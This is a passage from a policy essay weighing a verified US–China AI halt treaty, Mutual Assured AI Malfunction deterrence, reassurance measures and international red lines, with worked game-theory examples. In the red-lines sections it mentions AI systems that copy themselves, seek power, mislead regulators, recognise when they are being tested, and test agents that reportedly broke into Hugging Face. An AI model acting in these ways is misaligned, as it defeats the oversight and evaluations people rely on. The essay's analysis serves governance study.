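These limits are low. The large training run in the earlier example, at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is 350 times the ceiling, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Since anyone can download some of those models, the draft lets people keep using them but restricts further training. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. They compare it with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and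 other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

For a run in the monitored band, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both be on site, and both would have to approve the run in writing. Each government could therefore block the other's medium-sized projects, out of caution or to hold back a competitor.

Article V would give each party 120 days to move all large chip clusters to declared sites that inspectors could visit. The rule would cover every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each party would also have to update its register of clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

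The cut-off of 16 chips makes sense because so few chips would take a long time to reach the ceiling. Running at full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. But 1,600 hidden chips, costing roughly $50 million, could reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in a week. Inspectors would have to find secret sites that any large government could easily afford.

An open violation could be faster still. The 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier example would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and reach 3.5 × 10²⁶ in 100 days. If a run of the larger size were the dangerous one, the response window, the time the other side has to respond to a breakout, would be at most 100 days. Scher and colleagues concede that allowing chips to exist may leave too little time. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take a decade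 or more, but people would also lose much of the AI they use now. The draft allows a shorter response window to preserve those uses.

Article VIII would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Governments would track them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections.

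If inspectors found a violation, the parties would first go through a dispute-resolution process. They could then impose sanctions or visa bans and, if those failed, disrupt the project by other means. Gathering the chips at known sites would make them easier to disable. States outside the agreement would face controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and the same escalation if they persisted.

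### When the halt would end

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until advanced AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it, including years of success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. But they recognise that the agreement might not last that long. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between letting it continue and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves, which would be the original choice between S and R.

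Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead sets dates for a pause and a restart. A state may accept a pause more readily if it knows when the pause will end, and it would also know when to be ready for the restart. But near the end of the pause, a state might cheat by starting early, since it would have little to fear from the other side resuming work when both would soon resume anyway.

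Conditions avoid that problem but can create a deadlock. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China must both agree to any lasting change to the limits, so either could keep the halt in place even after the other believed alignment researchers had done enough.

### What states would give up

An essay in Lawfare calls AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because it would sacrifice scientific discoveries, cures for diseases and immense wealth. The essay points out that models cost almost nothing to copy, so the United States could share its best ones with China. Sharing might ease the fear of being left behind, but it would do nothing to prevent an accident with the shared system.

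Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean forgoing beneficial AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. They reply that people could keep using existing models, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more risk than governments accept from technologies such as nuclear power.

How much the forgone benefits matter depends on their size and on a government's patience. Suppose a government values each year without advanced AI at 1, and cares 3% less about each year than about the one before. Racing brings advanced AI at once but carries a 10% risk of losing everything, while a pause delays it by ten years and removes the risk. If advanced AI would raise the value of each year to 1.5, racing is worth 45 in total and the pause about 45.6. If it would raise the value to 2, racing is worth 60 and the pause about 58. With a 20%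 risk, the pause is worth more in both cases. A government that expected large enough benefits could therefore believe in a 10% risk of extinction and still prefer to race.

The example also assumes that people would use the ten years to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that some people who favour racing believe alignment research depends on having more capable systems to study, and perhaps on having those systems do the research. If so, a halt at today's level would delay the solution along with the problem. Scher and colleagues call it an irresponsible gamble to count on AI for this work, because systems good enough to solve the hard problems may already be too dangerous to trust. They may be right, but that shows only that going ahead is risky, not how much researchers could learn during a halt. In both versions of the example, a pause that only postponed the same 10% risk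 would be worth less than racing.

### Better algorithms

A fixed ceiling on compute could quickly become ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After five years at that rate, a model trained at the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP now, and nearly as capable as one that today's 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run could produce. Hobbyists' computers would eventually become dangerous as well.

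This is the reason for the limits on research. If they held efficiency gains to 20% a year, the same erosion would take thirty years. The treaty's technical body could also lower the ceiling. But progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so few chips that counting them would be useless.

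Research is also harder to observe than a data centre. A handful of people can work out a better training method on paper, although they need chips to test it at scale. More people could do this research if existing models could do much of the work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require much more intrusive inspections. When Scher and colleagues (2026) published their proposal in conference proceedings that July, they still believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they expected technical progress to weaken it.

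### The power of the inspectors

A body that monitors every large group of AI chips, examines companies' code and keeps track of researchers would have considerable power, which a government could abuse to watch its critics or steal trade secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider the alternative worse, because a successful race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Their safeguards include barring inspectors from taking data away from a training site and requiring the body to log access to the data.

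Under the draft, an executive council appoints the inspectorate's director and can veto the inspectorate's decisions. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China. The director can change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A company in Brazil or India would therefore be subject to rules controlled by two foreign governments, at least until the council admitted more members.

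For Washington and Beijing, the greater danger may be that the inspectorate is too weak. The council has to approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, and it acts only by consensus. As Article III is written, either country could apparently refuse an inspection on its own territory. The refusal would be suspicious, and the draft encourages each country to gather its own intelligence about the other. But each would have to decide from a refusal and some satellite images whether the other was cheating, with perhaps 100 days to respond.

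## The case for deterrence instead of a treaty

A state that suspects a rival of building superintelligence, but cannot send inspectors to check, could threaten to disable the project. If every major power expected its rivals to disable any such project, none might attempt one alone, even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in the United States, proposed this in March 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return.

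The sabotage could range from covert interference to an open attack on data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM is only partly like nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts first, to stop a rival from gaining power that the state might not survive. This makes the threat more credible in one respect, because a country protects itself by disabling a dangerous project but gains nothing by destroying another country's cities after losing its own.

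### When a state would act

Suppose state A is trying to build superintelligence and state B is deciding whether to disable the project. Let q be the chance, in B's judgement, that the project would end in A's dominance, and L what B would then lose. Let s be the chance that sabotage would prevent this, K the cost of the operation, and E the harm B expects from A's retaliation. B acts if

sqL > K + E.

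If L is 100 and q is 0.3, B expects to lose 30 by doing nothing. Suppose B would lose 2 by carrying out the operation and run a one-in-ten risk of a war in which it would lose 80, so that K + E is 10. If sabotage is sure to work, B acts, because it avoids an expected loss of 30 by accepting one of 10. If sabotage would work only one time in four, it reduces B's expected loss by only 7.5, so B leaves the project alone.

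Deterrence also requires A to foresee this and give up. With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, A gets 3 if both states hold back. Suppose it gets 4 if its project succeeds and 2 if B disables it. If the chance that B disables the project is x, A expects 4 − 2x from trying, so it does better by holding back when x is above one half. If success brings dominance worth 10 to A instead of 4, x has to be above seven eighths.

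A will put the chance that high only if B can see the project, can disable it and has time to act, and if both states know what would trigger an attack. Critics have challenged MAIM on all of these points.

### Seeing inside the data centre

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals can already see much of one another's AI work, because frontier AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to build underground easily, and most laboratories have very lax security. But the size of a data centre reveals little about the work inside, which foreign intelligence services would have to judge from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress, which is harder than its designers acknowledge. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), part of a series that does not represent the whole institute's views,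 adds that developers can improve a model considerably after training it, in ways they do not entirely foresee.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because the state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a more gradual process. States would spy on each other first, and those that fear each other's sabotage would come to prefer inspections to guesswork.

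A state could respond to the threat of sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by tightening its security. The security advice that follows from MAIM therefore conflicts with the advice of people who want to protect an American lead. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want American laboratories to adopt the very highest level of security, since rivals need to be able to observe their work. Lower security would also make American models easier to steal.

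### Sabotage may only delay

Developers who noticed that someone had interfered with a training run could restart it from a saved copy. The MIRI essay points out that even Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The essay's author has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either.

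Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, that neither country could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

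Delay might be enough between close rivals. If the United States leads China by six months and sabotage delays the American project by six months, the lead disappears. If both countries lose one month's work in every three to sabotage, a two-year project takes three years, which gives them another year to negotiate or make AI safer. A country far behind would gain much less from such delays. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that Russia, for instance, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

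*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a deeper difficulty in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that loses its programme to sabotage may be no worse off than one that gives it up. In the example, A would then get 3 after sabotage, not 2. Since it would get 3 by holding back and at least 3 by trying, it might as well try, however likely the sabotage. The threat deters A only if failure leaves it worse off than restraint would have, either because it has wasted a great deal of money or because the attacks spread to other things it values. The MIRI essay predicts that MAIM would have to rely on these wider attacks, which are more likely to lead to war.

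Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. That state has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it has a reason to avoid the methods that most alarm its rivals. If it hardens its sites and refuses to negotiate, its rivals at least learn what it intends.

Deterrence could still fail eventually if states protect their AI projects from sabotage. Delaney considers whether the United States might carry on in hardened underground data centres or spread a training run over many sites. He replies that AI chips are currently very concentrated, and that moving or shielding them would take enough time and money for China to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects did become very resistant to sabotage, states could threaten only missile attacks, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

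### An unclear trigger

Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of an activity worth deterring is "intelligence recursion", their name for the full recursive self-improvement that the Nobel laureates want to ban. They consider it the most plausible way for one country to become dominant, and a plausible way to create a system that nobody controls. They say disruption would clearly be justified if thousands of AI systems in a rival state were designing their successors without human involvement.

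AI research can be automated gradually, with each new model speeding up human researchers a little more, and no single step may seem worth a confrontation. The MIRI essay compares this to salami slicing, in which an aggressor takes one thin slice at a time. It adds that a model built to be good at programming will probably be good at AI research too, so it is hard to allow the first ability and forbid the second. A state that waits until the research is fully automatic will have almost no time left to act.

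Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems to want to test the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a term like "AGI" would be too vague, but they think talks could gradually clarify the limits and small acts of sabotage could serve as warnings.

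The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. If someone shut down the American power grid, everyone would know it had happened, and the uncertainty would be about the response. With automated research, a rival may also be unsure whether the forbidden act has happened. Covert sabotage is also a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say it can deter even if the victim cannot tell who did it, but such a victim may not know which of its activities to stop.

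The MIRI essay would move the trigger much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the gathering of enough compute for frontier AI. Rivals could see these activities more easily and would have longer to respond. But the earlier trigger would delay some of AI's other benefits, much like the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Even with a clear trigger, a government might not carry out a threat it had made in public.

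### The temptation to strike early

The time available to respond depends on how fast AI improves once it can do its own research. The MIRI essay says this could happen too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If he is right, there may be plenty of time but no obvious point at which to act.

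A state may sabotage a rival's project on suspicion alone if it expects to lose the chance later. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A's project is dangerous, and will know for certain in a year. As before, B would lose 100 if A became dominant, and would lose 10 by sabotaging the project, including the expected retaliation. Sabotage would work 80% of the time now but only 20% of the time in a year, after A has hardened its sites. Acting now is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 6. If B waits, it acts only if the project proves dangerous, which is worth 0.2 × (0.2 × 100 − 10) = 2. B does better to act now, although the project is probably harmless. If sabotage would still work 80% of the time in a year, waiting would be worth 0.2 × (0.8 × 100 − 10) = 14, and B would wait.

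This is why MAIM's supporters advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and wants Washington and Beijing to promise formally not to attack each other's projects. He thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM makes the first strike a permanent part of the system. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, whatever course AI development takes.

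In the example, hardening would bring peace if it were already in place. If sabotage had only a 40% chance of working today, it would spare B an expected loss of 8 but cause it a loss of 10, so B would not attack on suspicion. The danger comes while A is still building its defences, because B can see that sabotage will soon be less likely to work. Mazarr's plan would therefore be safest if both countries carried it out before either seriously feared the other's AI.

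Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to set out an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses that starts small and gives the other side a chance to back down at each step. That seems better than leaving governments to improvise. But going through each step takes time, and a government that thinks it has only weeks may skip the early ones.

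### How likely is it to work?

Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, quantified the argument in December 2025. He treated the United States as the leader and China as the state that might sabotage it.

| Step | His estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
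| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgement, and the result is sensitive to them. If each step were 80% likely, it would be 51%. The other 75% includes war, but also cases in which China never becomes alarmed or decides that it can copy American models quickly enough to keep up.

China might also hold back from attacking for fear of escalation. Nuclear powers have so far avoided major direct wars with one another, and AI data centres are so bound up with a country's economy and armed forces that an attack on them could look like the start of a larger conflict. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, away from critical infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. He thinks the American public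 would much rather avoid nuclear war than achieve dominance. But American leaders might see backing down as weak, or assume that China was bluffing because it has issued so many "final warnings" before.

### Reassuring the rival

A leading state could also try to make its rivals less afraid. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if powerful AI made it easy to do so. They call this "restraint", meaning holding back from using an advantage, not from developing AI.

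They see two main obstacles. A penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. A government's intentions can also change, because new leaders take office or power changes the existing ones.

Patell and Guest adapt a signalling game from Fearon, in which the rival does not know whether the United States is aggressive. Suppose an aggressive United States would gain 100 from dominance, and each side would lose 30 in a preventive war. If the United States would lose 20 in reputation by breaking a promise of good behaviour, an aggressive one would make the promise, wait until it was dominant, and break it for a net gain of 80. The rival can believe the promise only if the United States would lose at least 100 by breaking it. The rival would learn nothing if the United States gave up 20 in advance to show sincerity, because an aggressive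 government would gladly do the same to avoid losing 30 in a war.

They assess a wide range of measures:

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Patell and Guest's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Breaking them would cost support at home and abroad | Probably too weak alone; voters might not object, and a dominant state could ignore foreign opinion |
| Diplomacy | Regular contact gives evidence of intentions as they change | A useful complement, but talk is cheap |
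| Rules written into AI models' specifications | Models would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | A helpful signal, but no guarantee: models do not follow rules reliably and rivals could hardly check |
| Cautious appointments and more oversight by Congress | A sudden or secret attack would be harder to order | Weak singly, better in combination |
| Assets held by a third party | The United States would forfeit them if it attacked | Among the more promising signals, but the necessary amount may be politically impossible |
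| Weapons that work only in defence | They could not carry out a first strike | Speculative; they would have to make up much of the arsenal and resist deception |
| Automatic loss of key assets after a first strike | Attacking would carry a built-in penalty | Speculative; a false alarm could be disastrous |

Under the third-party scheme, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and still use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The scheme's weakness is that the United States might be strong enough to take them back by force. Even then, it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

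Some measures could backfire. New rules on weapons derived from AI, for example, might lead China to think the United States was about to have such weapons. Patell and Guest also think Washington is very unlikely to accept the more speculative measures today, and they are not sure it should.

They conclude that reassurance is very difficult if a rival is certain both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. They are more hopeful about a rival with doubts. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States crushed it, and would lose 30 in a preventive war that removed the danger. China then prefers war if it puts the chance of being crushed above 30%. Suppose it also sees a 70% chance of each of three things: that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would get it, and that the United States would then use it. The combined chance is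 about 34%, so China attacks. If reassurance lowers only the last figure, from 70% to 60%, the combined chance falls to about 29% and China waits. If China were certain of the first two, reassurance would have to bring the last figure below 30%.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this ignores that states could build trust deliberately. In the example, China does not have to trust the United States very much. But by the same calculation, trust-building measures help most when the rival's fear is already close to the level at which it would wait. Reassurance might need to last only a few years if China expected to catch up.

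### A threat that enforces an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to something they can verify. They do not present it as a permanent alternative to agreements. They say a minimal version of MAIM needs no new treaty, but the more stable versions include verification and enforcement. Delaney similarly thinks the arrangement needs verification to last, because a state that cannot confirm its rivals' compliance is under pressure to break out first.

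Sabotage without an agreement also places no limits on the saboteur's own AI projects. If China disabled American projects while continuing its own, Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate. The United States would be more willing to back down if China limited itself too, and if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably accept such limits. The two governments would then be negotiating mutual limits, which is most of what a treaty does.

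Supporters of a treaty have in turn moved towards deterrence. Scher and colleagues' draft allows the parties to disrupt a forbidden project if sanctions fail. A treaty could supply much of what MAIM lacks. Inspectors would make projects easier to see, and a limit on compute would give both sides the same threshold for action. If China refused to open a large data centre to inspectors as the treaty required, an American operation against the site would look less like the first move in a war. The treaty would still have to settle who decides whether a violation has occurred, since a state could allege one as a pretext for slowing down a competitor.

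## The case for starting with a few red lines

The United States and China would have to agree on compute limits, chip registers, inspections and the powers of a new agency before the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted could restrain anyone. Supporters of red lines would start with shared prohibitions on a few things that neither government wants anyone to do, and leave the harder bargaining for later.

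### Why start small

A long agreement gives each government more reasons to refuse. If a treaty has ten provisions and each has a 90% chance of being accepted by both sides, the chance that they accept all ten is about 35%. With three provisions, it is about 73%. This calculation assumes the provisions are independent, but negotiators can often trade a concession on one for a gain on another. Such trades take time, though, and governments that expect each other to cheat find them hard to arrange.

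A short list can also avoid some of the objections to larger plans. Dodge and Hochberg oppose a treaty because the United States would lose its lead, but it would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja need rivals to understand what would provoke sabotage, and an agreed prohibition could make that clear. Hendrycks has signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, as has Robert Trager, despite his doubts about a binding treaty.

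Shlomit Wagman, former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, doubts that Washington and Beijing will soon agree on privacy, censorship or the military use of AI. Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that they don't have to, since neither would benefit from losing control of a system that could copy itself, evade oversight or help someone cause a biological catastrophe. She wants them to agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more skilful attempts by AI systems to manipulate safety tests. When the signs appeared, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development.

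Her plan would stop developers before they reached a forbidden ability, which is safer than waiting until they have it. But it would bring back much of the bargaining that a short list is meant to avoid, because the two governments would have to choose the warning signs, measure them and decide what to pause.

### What the appeals ask for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and Western countries. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 they proposed five red lines, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out. No AI system should:

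- be capable of replicating or upgrading itself unless people expressly approve this and help with it;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

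The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, and a country would need to pass an international audit of its rules to keep access to global markets. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* later repeated that developers should prove this to their own national authorities. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic when the scientists presented the five lines to them, but the officials did not commit China to anything.

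The Global Call for AI Red Lines began in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. More than 300 prominent people, including OpenAI's chief scientist and several leading Chinese researchers, have signed its call for governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign offers ten examples of possible red lines, from nuclear launch decisions to child sexual abuse material, but leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats.

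That openness made the appeal easier to sign, but it also postponed the difficult part, which is agreeing on specific lines. The organisers say that the same six subjects came up independently at every workshop they held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on one roundtable, has a similar list that adds critical infrastructure and human rights, but it cautions that the participants did not reach full consensus on the specific red lines it describes. People who agree that biological weapons are a concern may still disagree about what an AI model should be allowed to explain to a biologist.

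The campaign hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026 and define clearer ones at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. It then hoped that a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers would open the way to treaty negotiations by the end of the year. Even if everything had gone to plan, the year would probably have ended with negotiations just starting and no enforceable agreement yet.

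As of early December, governments have announced no such agreement and will almost certainly miss the deadline. The Nobel peace laureates in Rome were still appealing for an agreement on the 4th. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. The campaign counts Vice President Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his Paris speech or the president's position.

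A third appeal came from politicians in office. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Union initially signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", launched alongside the UN General Assembly in September 2026. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. The United States and China did not sign. As the column describes it, the declaration proposes procedures but no bans. Companies would publish safety protocols, backed by mandatory testing and outside review, and governments would report serious incidents to one another. The UN would consider creating a body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds.

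### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

A prohibition can apply to a use (what people do with an AI system), a behaviour (what the system itself does) or a capability (what the system could do if it tried or if someone asked). The Global Call groups behaviours and capabilities together, but they differ in what another country could observe. The examples below come from the campaign's list, except for the power-seeking line, which comes from the Beijing statement. The assessments are rough.

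| Red line | Type | What another country could observe |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not decide to launch nuclear weapons | Use | Very little, because command systems are secret |
| Governments do not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | Use | A good deal, because the people affected may notice and complain |
| AI does not try to gain power | Behaviour | Some incidents, but people would disagree about which ones count |
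| AI does not copy itself without permission | Behaviour | Copies that spread across the internet, but not attempts inside a laboratory |
| No AI system can help someone build a weapon of mass destruction | Capability | Test results, if the developer allows access or has released the model |

States might find it easiest to agree to keep a human in nuclear launch decisions because they would give up so little, but compliance would be among the hardest to check. A government could remove the human by changing some software in a bunker.

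Some behaviours are also much easier to define than others. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on an OECD website, compares self-replication with power-seeking. Copying is an identifiable action, whereas power-seeking might include asking for more computing time to finish a harmless task, or even answering a question persuasively. The article suggests starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then using examples to narrow the grey area between them.

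Small differences in wording can change what a red line permits. The Beijing scientists would require human "approval and assistance" before a system improved itself, so a laboratory could not approve a fully automated project and then leave it running. The Global Call's example requires only explicit human authorisation, which the head of a laboratory could give. The laureates in Rome want to ban full recursive self-improvement whether or not anyone authorises it.

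Tests of behaviour are less conclusive than they look. Suppose inspectors send a model 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests and it refuses them all. They can then be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 0.3% of such requests. But a model with a compliance rate of 0.3% would still comply about 3,000 times if people sent it a million of them. People who want a harmful answer also search for requests that work instead of choosing them at random. And the model may behave differently during a test. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, has said that frontier models can recognise when they are being tested, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

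The article on the OECD website proposes that developers prove in advance that their systems will not cross a red line. It says that developers probably cannot prove this for many current language models. A government that applied this standard strictly would have to keep those models off the market, so a list of four or five prohibitions could restrict AI almost as severely as the treaty it was meant to precede. With a weaker standard of proof, states would be more likely to accept the list, but some violations would not be prevented.

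Limits on capabilities can also go out of date quickly. The Beijing scientists wrote their red line on cyberattacks in 2024. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether or not that attack did enough damage to cross the line, some systems may now be capable of one that would. A treaty with this prohibition might have to start by requiring companies to withdraw products they already sell.

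### Why "none" is easier to agree on than "a little"

Many limits on AI might be better for both countries than none, but the two governments still have to settle on the same one. The American economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had made no plan and could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station's main advantage as a meeting place was that each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling's work gave game theorists the term "focal point" for an outcome that players settle on because it stands out to all of them.

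Schelling thought enemies could find limits in war in the same way. The main armies in Europe during the Second World War had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation explains much of this. Schelling asked why the armies settled on no gas at all, rather than a small amount or gas against soldiers only. He answered that everyone understands "no gas", while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances.

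Suppose states A and B both want to limit fully automated AI research. They could ban it completely or choose one of four partial allowances. Each state names one of these five limits, and restraint begins only if both name the same one. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint gives each a payoff of 3 and mutual racing a payoff of 2, but here neither state can cheat once they have agreed. If they choose at random, they match one time in five, for an expected payoff of 2.2 each. If the complete ban stands out, so that each state names it with 80% probability and each partial allowance with 5%, they match 65% of the time and the expected payoff rises to 2.65.

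A state may choose a focal point even if it would prefer another option. Suppose A's payoff is 3.5 under one of the partial allowances and 2.8 under the ban. B will probably name the ban, so A expects 2.64 from naming it too and about 2.08 from naming its own favourite. A therefore names the ban. But if automated research were so valuable to A that the ban was worth only 1.5, A would rather race than accept the ban, however prominent it was.

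Real governments can talk to each other, but once they discuss allowing a little of an activity, they can answer each proposed limit with a slightly different one, and no number is an obvious place to stop.

A complete ban is also easier to police than a numerical limit. Suppose A has 100 large data centres and is secretly running fully automated AI research in eleven of them. Inspectors visit 20 at random and always recognise the research when they see it. Under a complete ban, finding one site proves a violation, and the inspectors have a 93% chance of finding at least one. If the treaty allowed the research at ten sites, they would have to find all eleven, a chance of about one in a billion. On average, they would find about two sites whether A was using the permitted ten or all eleven. Even under a complete ban, if A used only one site, the inspectors would have just a 20% chance of finding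 it.

The comparison with gas makes AI red lines look more promising than they are, because soldiers can tell when they have been attacked with gas. Even a clear, complete ban can fail. The Global Call cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, which prohibits its parties from having any biological weapons, as evidence that rivals can cooperate. But the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party. A focal point helps governments settle on a limit only if they already want the same one.

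### What Washington and Beijing have said about human control

The nearest existing case dates from a meeting in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). The White House published the statement, and the Chinese government's summary of the meeting repeated the point, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a Vietnamese news report by Báo Gia Lai.

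This line is simple in the way Schelling recommended, because it leaves no nuclear launch decisions to AI. But it covers only the decision itself, so AI could still interpret the radar data and recommend a launch to a president with ten minutes to choose.

The narrow statement came six months after broader talks on AI had gone badly. At those talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. The contrast supports starting small, although the leaders may have reached agreement simply because they had more authority than the officials in Geneva.

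The United States supports the idea but has not backed work on it through the United Nations. It voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, which encouraged countries to study the dangers together, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen is broader, but its status is much less certain. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. It mentions no agreement about military decisions, although it does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. VOA found that no written statement from the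 talks included the military understanding. The public evidence of an agreement in 2026 is an American official's television interview, whereas both governments put the nuclear line in writing in 2024.

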